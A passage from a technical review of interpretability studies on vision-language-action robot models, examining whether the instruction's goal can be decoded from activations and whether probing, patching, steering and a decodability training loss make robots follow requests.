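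With the smaller model, the controller completed 42.4% of tasks, nearly the same as LLaRP, a comparable system that uses only the last layer (42.0%). It did better than LLaRP on instructions that identify an object by its spatial relation to another (13.6% against 8%), but worse with unfamiliar objects (89.2% against 95%).

Zhang and colleagues then varied which quarter of the layers the controller could use. On spatial instructions, success was 8% with layers 1 to 8 and 11% with layers 8 to 16. On instructions that depend on context, success reached 33% around layers 16 to 24 and fell to 28% when the final layers were included. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 29% with early layers to 89% with the full model. They conclude that early layers handle space, middle layers context and late layers abstraction.

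The differences on spatial instructions are only three points, and the contextual result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the full controller scored 37.9%. More importantly for goal probes, the controller contains many trained nonlinear networks and has to navigate a house. It can therefore fail even when the goal is perfectly decodable, or compute a goal that the layer has not computed. The experiment is a reason to probe layers other than the last, but it doesn't show where in the model the goal can be decoded.

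### Why nearly 100% and 51.5% can both be right

The word probe tests whether the object's name can be decoded, while the patch probe tests whether the name is linked to the right part of the image. A model can preserve the name through every layer without ever making that link. OpenWAM as released may well be such a case, since its text encoder supplies "white shoe" to every block, but very little about the request can be decoded from the shoe's patches.

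Where a probe can decode the goal also depends on which tokens can attend to which. OpenVLA places the image patches before the words, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Its patches therefore have the same activations whatever the instruction, and a patch probe would score exactly 50% at every layer, even if OpenVLA followed every command. Any link between the request and the object has to form in the word or action tokens. In π0.5, patches and words can attend to each other, so a patch probe would be a fair test.

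Even within π0.5, probes on the backbone reach close to 100% accuracy in one study and at most 76.4% in the other. The word probe averages only the instruction's words, which in Jiang and colleagues' set differ by one object name. Any classifier limited to the instruction's words should also be almost perfect at layer 0 on LIBERO-Goal, because each task has its own sentence. Accuracy there was only 56.4%, which suggests that the classifier received more than the words, perhaps an average that mixed a few words with hundreds of image tokens. Too few examples could also have lowered the accuracy.

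A probe can also score near chance when the signal is small but consistent. At block 8 of the LIBERO version of OpenWAM, the instruction-dependent part I, averaged over held-out scenes, has length 3.4, while the average of the part of the difference between the objects that doesn't depend on the instruction has length 26.1. The direction of I was still similar in two separate groups of scenes, with a cosine of 0.85. A probe that must classify every object with one set of weights can easily lose such a signal among differences in appearance. This may explain the 51.5% score, but that score came from a different checkpoint, so the explanation hasn't been demonstrated.

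### Late refinement steps and other gaps

There is little evidence about the stage between the backbone and the finished movement. π0.5 refines its actions in ten steps through the 18 layers of its expert, which gives 180 combinations of step and layer. GR00T N1.7 has 128 and Fast-WAM 300. Jiang and colleagues examined this stage by using each model's own output layer to turn intermediate activations into movements. They measured how far apart the movements are under two instructions, but not whether a classifier could identify the requested object.

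Probing for the goal in the late steps would need more care than probing for it in the words. The action tokens start the first step as random noise, but by the last step they contain an almost finished movement. A probe at the last step could therefore decode the goal directly from that movement, even at the expert's first layer. Comparing this probe with one trained only on the unfinished movement would show how much information about the goal the activations add.

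The most useful recordings would be of failures, in which someone asks for the milk and the arm moves toward the ketchup. If a probe on the late action tokens still decoded "milk", the request would have survived until near the end of the model. If it decoded "ketchup" while the activations at the instruction's words still encoded "milk", the request would have been lost somewhere between those words and the late action tokens. The researcher would also have to train the probe on such failures, because in successful runs the requested object and the object the arm moves toward are the same.

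Ji and colleagues probe only the patches of the current camera image, so their results also don't cover the tokens for future frames in WAMs. A model that generates video could have no decodable goal in the current patches and still show the gripper closing on the right object a second later. A patch probe on the predicted frames would detect the goal there, but it might be decoding the movement shown in the frames rather than the instruction.

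## Does the model act on the goal that a probe can decode?

A probe can read a part of an activation that the rest of the model ignores. Take an activation with only two ingredients,

h = s·u + g·w,

where the number s identifies the scene, g is 1 when someone asks for milk and −1 when they ask for ketchup, and u and w are two different directions. Suppose the next step computes the movement as a = Mh. If Mw = 0, the movement is the same whether g is 1 or −1, yet a linear probe that measures h along w names the requested object every time. Real robot models aren't this simple, but training gives their later layers no reason to use g when s already predicts the demonstrated movement.

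Testing whether a model uses g requires changing g inside the model, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the arm acts differently. To interpret the result, we need to know how the arm behaves without this change, so this section starts with that behaviour.

### Which object the arm goes for

Jiang and colleagues kept each scene fixed and asked the robot for a different visible object within reach. They counted a robot as going for an object if it made a committed approach or tried to grasp it. LingBot-VA, one of the models they tested, is a WAM that learns to predict future frames and actions together.

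| Model and setting | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Fast-WAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
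| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Every model did worse than a robot choosing among the six objects at random, which would go for the requested one in 16.7% of trials. Clumsiness doesn't explain this, at least for π0.5 in simulation, because it completed the task almost nine times in ten once it had headed for the requested object, although those may have been the easier requests.

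The wording of the instruction still affected success. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one table, replacing the object names with random nouns lowered π0.5's success from 98.0% to 81.5% and Fast-WAM's from 97.0% to 49.0%. The remaining verbs and prepositions were probably enough to identify many of the tasks. On LIBERO-Object, the same change lowered π0.5's success by less than two percentage points.

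Grant and colleagues went further and removed the instruction altogether. The table gives success with the proper instruction, then with an empty one.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% |
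| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | | 97.0% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | | | |

They conclude that models use the instruction only when the scene doesn't determine the goal. The contrast between Object and Goal supports this for four of the five models. But π0.5 did worse on Object than on Spatial, even though an Object scene fully determines the target, and SmolVLA failed all 500 trials on Object.

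The likely reason is that an empty instruction removes the goal and is also unlike anything in the training data. SmolVLA also failed when given a single token or irrelevant text. Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 completed 64.9% of Object trials with an irrelevant sentence, about twice the rate of Grant and colleagues' π0.5 with an empty instruction. The two models were fine-tuned separately, so the comparison is loose, but π0.5 seems to need some sentence to move normally, almost regardless of its meaning.

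Telling π0.5 not to do a task didn't reduce how often it did the task. It did the task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%) when told not to, and in 26 of 30 (86.7%) when told to. The difference of three trials is too small to conclude that negation makes the model more likely to do the task.

Grant and colleagues also report that changing the object's name didn't significantly change where π0.5's gripper finished, and infer that the name doesn't determine where the arm goes. The LIBERO-Object results are weak evidence for this because every task there ends at the basket, so the gripper should finish in about the same place whether it delivers milk or ketchup.

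### How much the action tokens take from the words

One way to look for influence without interfering is to add up what the action tokens receive through attention. For action token i and input token j, Jiang and colleagues computed

e_ij = Σ A_ij · (v_j W),

summed over all layers and attention heads. A_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the vector that token j passes on, and W is the matrix that writes it into the action token. The share of token j is the length of e_ij divided by the total length for all input tokens.

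In π0.5, the instruction's words had a share of 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. In GR00T N1.7, their share was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin and 13.5% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues take the small shares as a sign that the instruction contributes weakly to the action.

These numbers are hard to turn into a measure of use. Lengths don't capture direction, so two image tokens that push the action in opposite directions both count in full even if their effects cancel. The measure also assigns each contribution to the token that delivered it. In π0.5 the image tokens can attend to the words, so a request for milk that reaches the arm through the image patches showing the milk counts as vision.

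The shares don't track behaviour well either. An irrelevant sentence cut π0.5's success on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 48.9%, even though the share there, only 1.7%, would suggest that the wording makes almost no difference.

Jiang and colleagues also show one case in which the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. π0.5 then grasped the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the attention caused the grasp, and a single example couldn't establish that.

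### Removing a direction

The simplest intervention deletes what the probe reads. If w has length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (wᵀh)w,

and a probe that measures along w now gets zero for every recording. If the robot needed that information to choose between the milk and the ketchup, it should start choosing badly.

Either result can mislead. If removing w doesn't change the robot's behavior, the model may hold another copy of the goal in a different direction, token or layer. If the robot fails, w may also have carried other information, such as the arm's position. Researchers therefore also remove random directions to measure how much damage any deletion of that size does.

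Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran this kind of test, with a control, on VLA-Adapter, which feeds the output of a lightly fine-tuned language model, Qwen, into a separate action policy. They estimated 32 directions that distinguish an original instruction from its paraphrases on eight LIBERO-Goal tasks, then removed them on the two remaining tasks. The average gap between the actions for the two wordings fell from 0.436 to 0.228, and success in 20 trials rose from 55% to 90%. Removing 32 random directions instead left the gap at 0.439.

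So those directions affect the arm, but they encode the instruction's wording, which the robot would be better off ignoring. An equivalent test for the goal would estimate the directions that separate "milk" from "ketchup" and check whether removing them stops the robot from following the request.

Grant and colleagues used linear probes to predict π0.5's actions with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. When they removed the activation directions that predicted those actions, the robot failed. A robot would likely fail without the directions that encode its movement, so this is little evidence about whether the model acts on a goal that a probe can decode.

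In a more relevant experiment, Grant and colleagues took the 20 numbers that best separate LIBERO-Goal tasks at the action expert's last layer and copied them from a run of task A into a run of task B. If those numbers determined the task, the arm should have switched to A. It still completed B every time on three of five task pairs, and two-thirds of the time on a fourth.

Copying the 15 numbers most closely tied to movement, as a control, made just as little difference, so that result is weak evidence that the decodable goal has no influence. Swapping 1% to 2% of the activation may be too small a change to matter, whatever the numbers encode.

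### Patching one layer

Activation patching replaces more at once. A researcher runs the model on the same scene with "milk" and with "ketchup", copies activations from the ketchup run into the milk run, and measures how far the action moves:

share of the gap closed = 1 − d(patched, ketchup) / d(milk, ketchup),

where d is the distance between two actions. A value of 1 means that the patched activations carry everything that made the two runs differ. The method can't reveal much if the two runs hardly differ to begin with. And if a researcher patches enough tokens, the rest of the milk run becomes a copy of the ketchup run, which proves nothing about any particular signal.

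In VLA-Adapter, Yin and Zhang replaced a single feature, the Qwen output that enters the last block of the action policy, in a run with a paraphrased instruction. They used the value from a run with the original instruction. The patch closed 96.8% of the gap and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

This is the cleanest positive patching result so far, but both instructions in each pair ask for the same task. It shows where a change of wording disrupts the action. It doesn't show that the same patch could turn a request for one task into a request for another.

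Yin and Zhang also tested the role of goals more directly. Using the same image, they compared each model's action under a paraphrase with its actions under the original instructions for all ten tasks. The closest match was the correct task in 94.1% of cases for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% for guessing. So when the objects on the table don't determine the goal, the requested task usually shapes the movement.

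In 100 examples, Jin and colleagues patched OpenVLA by copying its layer 16 activations from a run with a changed target, such as "ramekin" in place of "black bowl", into the original run. Only 37% of the patched actions moved towards the action for the new target. The patch increased the average distance to that action from 1.290 to 1.344, which widened the gap by about 4% under the formula above.

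Jin and colleagues' probe identified the target perfectly at this same layer, but they rightly don't conclude that OpenVLA ignores the information the probe reads. Even typing the new target into the instruction clearly changed the action in only 8% of the same 100 examples, counting a change as clear if it was larger than nearly all those caused by rewording, so there was little effect for a patch to transfer.

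The patch probably also covered only some of the tokens. If it had copied every token at layer 16, all the later layers would have received the values from the ketchup run (or here, the ramekin run), and the first action token would have been identical to that run's.

In the newest of these patching studies, from October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi compared two models. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and changed each instruction in up to five ways: a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction such as "left" for "right", an object that wasn't in the scene, and an empty instruction. They restored the original activations at one layer of the action expert at a time. The layers that mattered most differed between the two models, but early layers were important in both.

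Reversing the direction in an instruction had some of the largest effects in both models, while naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an object that wasn't on the table had about as much effect as replacing it with a synonym.

All of these scores measure how well the model predicts the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, a robot that follows the new instruction and one that is confused by it will both deviate from the demonstration. As Wulff and Cangelosi point out, the study establishes where language influences the action, but not whether that influence is correct.

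They also tested attribution patching, a popular shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effects of real patching with much less compute. The estimates correlated with real patching at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for reversed directions. A map of π0.5 based on attribution patching alone is therefore of little use.

### Replaying a whole run

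Grant and colleagues extended patching from a single moment to an entire run. They recorded π0.5's activations during task A, then gave the robot the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote the corresponding activations at every step with the recorded ones. They replaced the outputs of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert for all 50 action tokens.

The robot's actions followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, and it completed task B in 2.6%. Random vectors of the same size, put in the same place, disrupted the robot without steering it towards A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements as programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object.

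There is a much duller explanation. The expert's layers run from 0 to 17, so layer 17 is the last one. Overwriting its entire output replaces everything that the final readout receives, and the camera and the instruction can no longer affect the result. Grant and colleagues derive the consequence themselves in their appendix:

final action = action from run A + (noise in run B − noise in run A).

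With matched noise, the output was exactly the recorded action. Because the robot was replaying a recording, its destination gives almost no evidence about how π0.5 chooses a target without intervention.

The same problem affects their test on a physical UR10e arm. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When one task was replayed under the other's instruction, the arm performed the replayed task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 0 of 49 without replay. When the experimenters moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and often closed its gripper on nothing.

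A played-back movement would do exactly that. In the comparison run, without replay and with the ordinary instruction for the task, the same policy reached the displaced object. At least on this arm, then, π0.5 was using the camera to find its target.

Grant and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the replay, blending recorded and live activations so that the live run kept some influence. When the recording made up a quarter of the blend, 4 of 35 runs followed task A, and when it made up half, 34 of 35 did. The recording's true share was above half in the second case, because the blend at layer 16 had already changed what layer 17 computed.

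The results for other models depend heavily on the scoring method. For X-VLA, the recorded task won in 99.8% of comparisons excluding near-ties, but only 39.5% including them. GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0% when the comparison used actions and 6.7% when it used the gripper's velocity.

Replay had a weaker effect on SmolVLA (52.1%), which Grant and colleagues attribute to the way its backbone and expert alternate. The intervention itself was also weaker, which could explain the result. For technical reasons, they overwrote only part of each SmolVLA layer's output and let the model compute the rest as usual.

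### Steering the backbone without an instruction

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them:

h′ = h + αv,

where v might be the average difference between runs that ask for milk and runs that don't, and α sets the dose. If the arm then goes for the milk, v can control the choice. It doesn't follow that the model normally makes the choice that way, since a large enough push may produce behaviour that no ordinary input would.

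Grant and colleagues tried this in the language pathway, and the result is their paper's best causal evidence about goals. In scenes that allow several tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the activations to restore one particular task. For most models, they edited only the positions the instruction had occupied. The table shows how many times the models completed that task.

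| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler plus steering | 113/150 | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler plus random vector | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler plus another task's vector | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

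The edit restored the goal in four of the five models. In π0.5, adding one direction at every instruction position was enough. The other three needed a separate vector for each position, and in SmolVLA the single averaged direction failed in all 150 trials.

Copying the true activations worked even better (137 of 150 in π0.5), but that is close to giving the model the instruction again. The single-direction result is more informative because one direction contains much less information than the full instruction.

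In π0.5, editing the goal changed the robot's behavior at layers 2 and 5, but an earlier pilot had found no edit that worked at layers 9 and 13. This is striking for anyone who uses probes, because Grant and colleagues' own probe decoded the goal best at layer 13, with 76.4% accuracy. The goal was presumably harder to decode at layer 2.

The architecture may explain this. Each layer of π0.5's expert attends to the corresponding backbone layer, and the image tokens attend to the instruction tokens throughout the backbone. By layer 13, the other tokens may already contain the information they need from the instruction. A probe on the instruction tokens there would then decode the goal very clearly, even though the model makes little further use of that representation.

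This evidence is limited because the vectors came from successful runs in the same scenes, so they restored tasks that the robot already knew. The filler also didn't compete with the restored goal. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether the goal could override a strong habit, as it must when someone asks for the object next to the ketchup in a scene where the robot usually picks up the ketchup. When they added another task's vector, they counted only how often the robot completed the chosen task. Counting how often it carried out the other task could have made the case for control even stronger.

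In a related experiment, they replayed backbone activations from runs with the correct instruction into runs with no instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. The backbone had processed the instruction in the recorded runs, so the replay restored the goal along with the picture, although they present the result as evidence that vision dominates.

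### The place where the object used to be

Zhang and colleagues' *Seeing Is Not Reaching* argues for a third possibility besides following the instruction or following the scene, in which the instruction does affect the action, but the model uses it to recall a remembered location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 behaved this way, while the other three models tested (OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA) went to the original target's location.

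To test whether π0.5 could still locate a moved object, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the object's name to the image. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on it rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, the fine-tuned π0.5's attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention to the object stayed near the average. So π0.5 apparently locates the object but usually reaches somewhere else.

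They explain this with two routes from the instruction to the action. In the first, image tokens attend to the object's name, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the second, action tokens attend directly to the words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by preventing one set of tokens from attending to another, and counted how often π0.5 reached an object that had swapped places with another.

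| π0.5 with the requested object moved | Reached it, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No route blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route from the words blocked | 64 |

(The count of 29 is lower than the 42 given earlier for the same test because it leaves out two tasks in which the object's new position was another task's usual one.)

The drop to zero would be weak evidence on its own, since blocking attention can damage a model. The rise to 64 is stronger evidence, because damage doesn't normally make a robot better at finding things, and reaches to the object's old place fell by nearly half at the same time. The direct route seems to carry the memory of the object's old position, and the route through the image its actual position.

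π0 never reached for the moved object under either cut. This is consistent with its attention, which never followed the object.

Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. This is because both routes lead to the same spot when the milk is in its usual place. An experimenter who tested only familiar scenes would conclude that the direct route has no effect.

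VLA-Trace, a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, compares π0.5 and OpenVLA across training checkpoints and blocks attention between parts of the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, cutting the action expert's direct access to the instruction did little harm on the original LIBERO tasks, while disrupting the exchange between words and image in the backbone could do far more. Grant and colleagues summarise the study's overall finding as good grounding in the visual scene but trouble following detailed instructions.

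The finding about direct access agrees with the earlier result of 199 out of 200. But a robot could succeed on the original tasks either by following the instruction or by repeating a habit, so VLA-Trace's cuts show which connections it needs for familiar tasks but don't show which of those would carry a new instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swann and colleagues (2026), who copied π0.5's image tokens from a run with one instruction into a run with another. This could make the arm switch to the other target. OpenVLA's results don't include a patch like this, which changes both the goal and the arm's movement. The experiment also supports the idea that π0.5's image tokens carry usable information about the instruction.

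### Which explanation fits which model

The scene prior best explains OpenVLA-OFT's behavior. The model kept 96% of its success on LIBERO-Object without any instruction, it returned to the original place when asked for something else, and steering its backbone towards a goal didn't work. Its 12% success on LIBERO-Goal without an instruction shows that it does use language when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

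SmolVLA based its actions on the scene when the request changed, but did nothing useful without a proper instruction. Both can be true if the instruction triggers action but the scene determines which action. On the empty-instruction test alone, SmolVLA would have appeared to follow instructions most closely of the five models.

π0 and π0-FAST fit the remembered-place account. In these models the answer to whether the goal gets used is yes, since a new name sends the arm to a new place. The trouble is that they use the name without checking where the object is. A probe for "milk" would be right about the request and about its influence, and the robot would still miss the carton.

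GR00T N1.7, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA went to the original object in at least 96% of LIBERO trials, which suggests that they follow the scene prior. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these models, so nobody has ruled out that some of those trials were reaches to a remembered place where the original target happened to be. VLA-Adapter has a different problem, because unfamiliar wording disrupts its policy even on a task it has learned. The original OpenVLA's action sensitivity is too low for the patching result to distinguish between explanations.

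π0.5 is the hard case. Jiang and colleagues found that it stayed with the original object in 86.5% of trials, and Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the new object's old place. Zhang and colleagues used only five pairings of scene and request for this, against 50 possible substitutions in the other study, and the fine-tuned models may differ. The overlaps in position described earlier could account for some of the disagreement, but hardly for all of it.

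The interventions show that the goal π0.5 decodes has some effect on its actions, though something else usually outweighs it. Adding one direction to the model's backbone selects a task, and blocking the route through the image stops the model from finding a moved object.

A single experiment could distinguish between the accounts. The original target and the ketchup would sit in different spots, both away from the ketchup's usual place. The experimenter would keep the original instruction and steer the backbone towards "ketchup" at layer 2. If the arm still goes to the original target, habit has overridden the steered goal. If it goes to the ketchup's usual place, the steered goal has retrieved a memorised location. If it goes to the ketchup, the model can act on the goal that the probe decodes, even when that goal conflicts with the instruction.

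## Does making the goal easier to decode make the robot follow instructions?

Ji and colleagues changed how the model learns, rather than steering or patching the activations of a trained model. When they trained OpenWAM on demonstrations with competing instructions, the robot followed more instructions and the patch probe's average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 77.5%. This doesn't show that either improvement caused the other. So they trained the model directly for decodability, using a method they call linear-decodability supervision (LDS), and then checked what the robot did.

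### A probe inside the training loss

LDS attaches a linear head to the image tokens at three of OpenWAM's 30 blocks (9, 19 and 29). Like the patch probe, the head identifies the parts of the image that belong to the instructed object, but its errors also update the model's weights. Training therefore pushes the model to mark the instructed object in a way that a weighted sum can detect.

Each head reads one token at a time, so it can't compare neighbouring patches. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and gives each cell a score z, which should be positive for the instructed object and negative elsewhere. The loss for one block is

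0.50 · mean over target of log(1 + e^(−z))
+ 0.45 · mean over other candidates of log(1 + e^z)
+ 0.05 · mean over background of log(1 + e^z).

The background gets little weight, for the same reason that the patch probe's main score leaves it out. L_aux is the average of this loss over the three blocks, and the whole model trains on

L_total = L_FM + 0.25 · L_aux,

where L_FM is its usual loss for predicting video and actions.

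L_FM uses the original demonstrations, while L_aux needs only an opening image, an instruction and a mask that shows where the target is, so nobody has to demonstrate the new task. This is useful for public robot datasets, whose original scenes may be impossible to recreate. The labels for LIBERO-CF cover 150 images with two instructions each, and training takes 1,024 updates. After training, Ji and colleagues discard the heads, so the robot gets no map of the target when it runs.

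An alternative is to collect more demonstrations, but this doesn't always work well. Hou and Zhao raised success from 0% to 90% by training on a single new task, but only to 28% by training on many.

### Results on three models

Ji and colleagues applied LDS to OpenWAM, LingBot-VA and a third WAM, InternW0-Δ. The table gives success rates before and after.

| Test | OpenWAM | InternW0-Δ | LingBot-VA |
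|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | 5.1% → 65.1% | 23.5% → 74.6% | 12.3% → 29.8% |
| LangGap | 19.9% → 60.7% | 37.5% → 71.4% | 16.3% → 21.5% |
| RoboTwin-IF, picking | 6.0% → 71.2% | 0.0% → 61.6% | 4.8% → 34.8% |
| RoboTwin-IF, placing | 9.2% → 37.6% | 18.0% → 33.2% | 14.4% → 13.2% |
| Real robot, buttons | 0% → 100% | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Real robot, puzzle pieces | 0% → 100% | 20% → 100% | 0% → 60% |
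| Original LIBERO tasks | 94.0% → 89.2% | 96.0% → 96.8% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

OpenWAM's gripper reached the requested object in 90.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 14.4%, and the robot completed the old task in 11.4%, down from 80.9%. So the method changed which object the arm went for, and many of the remaining failures happened after the arm had reached the right one.

In the most striking test, all 677 training clips showed the robot pressing the red button, and Ji and colleagues then asked it to press the green or blue one. Each model had only ten trials, so even a perfect score is an imprecise estimate of how often the model follows the instruction.

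LingBot-VA benefited much less. On LIBERO-CF's Object suite, its success rate rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%, and the share of trials in which it reached the requested object rose from 7.0% to 9.4%. In the placing tasks, LDS reduced the share of trials with a valid grasp from 95.2% to 64.4%. Ji and colleagues suspect that this is because LingBot-VA uses the same feed-forward weights for video and actions, so a change meant for one disturbs the other.

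They also report that InternW0-Δ beat the strongest baseline on LIBERO-CF by 26.8 percentage points. That baseline, which scored 47.8%, was π0.5 fine-tuned with the method from *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which keeps the loss insensitive to small changes in the weights. The comparison isn't like for like, because the models differ and 46 of the 50 LIBERO-CF tasks supplied location labels for LDS.

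In a separate, more informative run, Ji and colleagues withheld every label from 7 of the 24 labeled LIBERO-CF scenes. OpenWAM succeeded in 49.6% of trials in scenes without labels and InternW0-Δ in 67.7%, so most of the gain carried over. Less carried over on LangGap, where InternW0-Δ scored 45.8% in scenes without labels, not far above the 37.5% it scored on the whole benchmark before LDS.

### Two signals in the same activations

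Surprisingly, encoding the target more clearly helps even when a robot already encodes it but doesn't act on it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, which do respond to the request but respond more strongly to the habitual object.

Suppose a scene contains milk (object A) and ketchup (object B), and the robot has learned to take the ketchup. Let x_AB be the activation at the ketchup's patches when the instruction names the milk, so that the first letter gives the instruction and the second the object. Their account is

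x_AA = v_A + I
x_AB = v_B + P
x_BA = v_A
x_BB = v_B + P + I.

Here v_A and v_B represent the objects' appearance. I is a marker on whichever object the instruction names, and P is a marker that is always on the ketchup, whatever the instruction.

Subtracting the ketchup's activation from the milk's under each instruction gives

Δ_A = x_AA − x_AB = (v_A − v_B) − P + I
Δ_B = x_BA − x_BB = (v_A − v_B) − P − I.

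Only I changes sign between the two lines, so

I = ½(Δ_A − Δ_B)
U = ½(Δ_A + Δ_B) = (v_A − v_B) − P.

In these equations, x_AA − x_BA would also equal I. The longer calculation is safer in practice because new wording may shift every patch by the same amount, and subtracting one object from the other cancels that shift.

P can't be isolated in the same way, because it always stays with the ketchup. For example, with single numbers instead of vectors, v_A = 5, v_B = 3, P = 4 and I = 1 give the four activations 6, 7, 5 and 8. Changing v_B to 7 and P to 0 gives the same four numbers. The recordings therefore can't be used to distinguish a habit marker on the ketchup from the ketchup's ordinary appearance, which is why Ji and colleagues measure the combined quantity U. Separating the two would require showing the same objects to a model with a different habit, such as a second copy trained to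 take the milk.

To see how the signals compete, Ji and colleagues estimated a direction in these differences that the robot's action depends on, and measured U and I along it. These are the values at block 8 in scenes without labels, where a positive total favours the milk:

| | U | I | Total when asked for milk (U + I) | Total when asked for ketchup (U − I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LDS | −9.5 | 2.8 | −6.7 | −12.3 |
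| After LDS | −5.5 | 12.8 | 7.3 | −18.3 |

Before LDS the total is negative under both instructions, so the arm goes for the ketchup either way. Afterwards its sign follows the instruction.

The account also explains why LDS would have this effect. A linear head with weights w has to favour the milk under one instruction and the ketchup under the other:

w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0, which together require w·I > |w·U|.

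Training can satisfy this most easily by enlarging the I that is already there. In the same scenes, the average I grew in length from 3.4 to 14.1 and kept nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.90), while the average U shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9.

### Changing the signals without training

If the account is right, editing either signal in the original OpenWAM should redirect the arm. Ji and colleagues tested this at block 8, in 132 LIBERO-CF scenes with two candidate objects. One edit added 32 times I to the requested object's patches. The other used the average direction of U to move the habit signal from the usual object to the requested one.

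| Model | Requested task completed, of 132 | In the 36 scenes without LDS labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM, unedited | 5 (3.8%) | 2 |
| I strengthened | 70 (53.0%) | 17 |
| U moved | 67 (50.8%) | 11 |
| Trained with LDS | 77 (58.3%) | 13 |

With the original instructions, every version still completed at least 131 of the 132 tasks, so the edits didn't damage the robot's skills.

Strengthening I is the more convincing test, because I comes from the original model's own response to a change of words. The result shows that the later layers can act on this direction, which rules out the simplest version of "decodable but ignored", in which nothing downstream uses it. But I was multiplied by 32, which gave it a length of around 200, about three times that of U in a typical scene. Ji and colleagues also used the simulator's masks to choose which patches to edit, so the edit itself gave the model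 the object's location. They don't report adding a random vector of the same length to the same patches, so some of the effect could come from making one object stand out. Another useful test would be to add I to the wrong object's patches and see whether the arm goes to that object.

The edit to U is harder to interpret than it looks. Subtracting the whole of U from the milk's patches under the request for milk gives

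x_AA − U = v_B + P + I = x_BB,

which is the activation of requested ketchup. Adding U to the ketchup's patches likewise turns them into unrequested milk. A complete edit would therefore swap the two objects' representations, and a robot that always takes the ketchup would reach for the milk's position even if no separate habit marker existed. The actual edit was less extreme, because averaging U over many scenes cancels some of the differences in appearance. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that appearance remains part of it. The result shows that U affects which object the arm chooses, but not that P exists as a separate signal.

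A third experiment avoids artificial doses. Ji and colleagues took the opening frame's activations at block 8 of the LDS-trained model, put them into the original model, and ran its later layers unchanged. They scored how far the first 32 movement commands approached the requested object rather than the other one. This closed 98% of the gap between the two models in scenes with LDS labels and 88% in scenes without. So the original model's later layers could already use a clear marker, and LDS mostly worked by supplying one. This is the strongest evidence for the account, although it covers only the start of each run.

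Zhang and colleagues, whose pathway cuts separated two routes from words to action in π0.5, found competition there too, but between an object's current place and its remembered one. They turned the cuts into a correction that needs no training:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where v is the model's predicted change to the action at one refinement step, v_g is the part that depends on the route through the image, and v_d is the part that comes directly from the words. With objects moved from their usual places, strengthening the first and removing the second raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

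Fang and colleagues had tried a blunter method, exaggerating the whole difference between acting with and without the instruction. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate only from 13.2% to 16.8%. The benchmarks differ, but we would expect a small gain if the instruction carries both the right signal and a misleading one.

### Does the result vindicate decodability?

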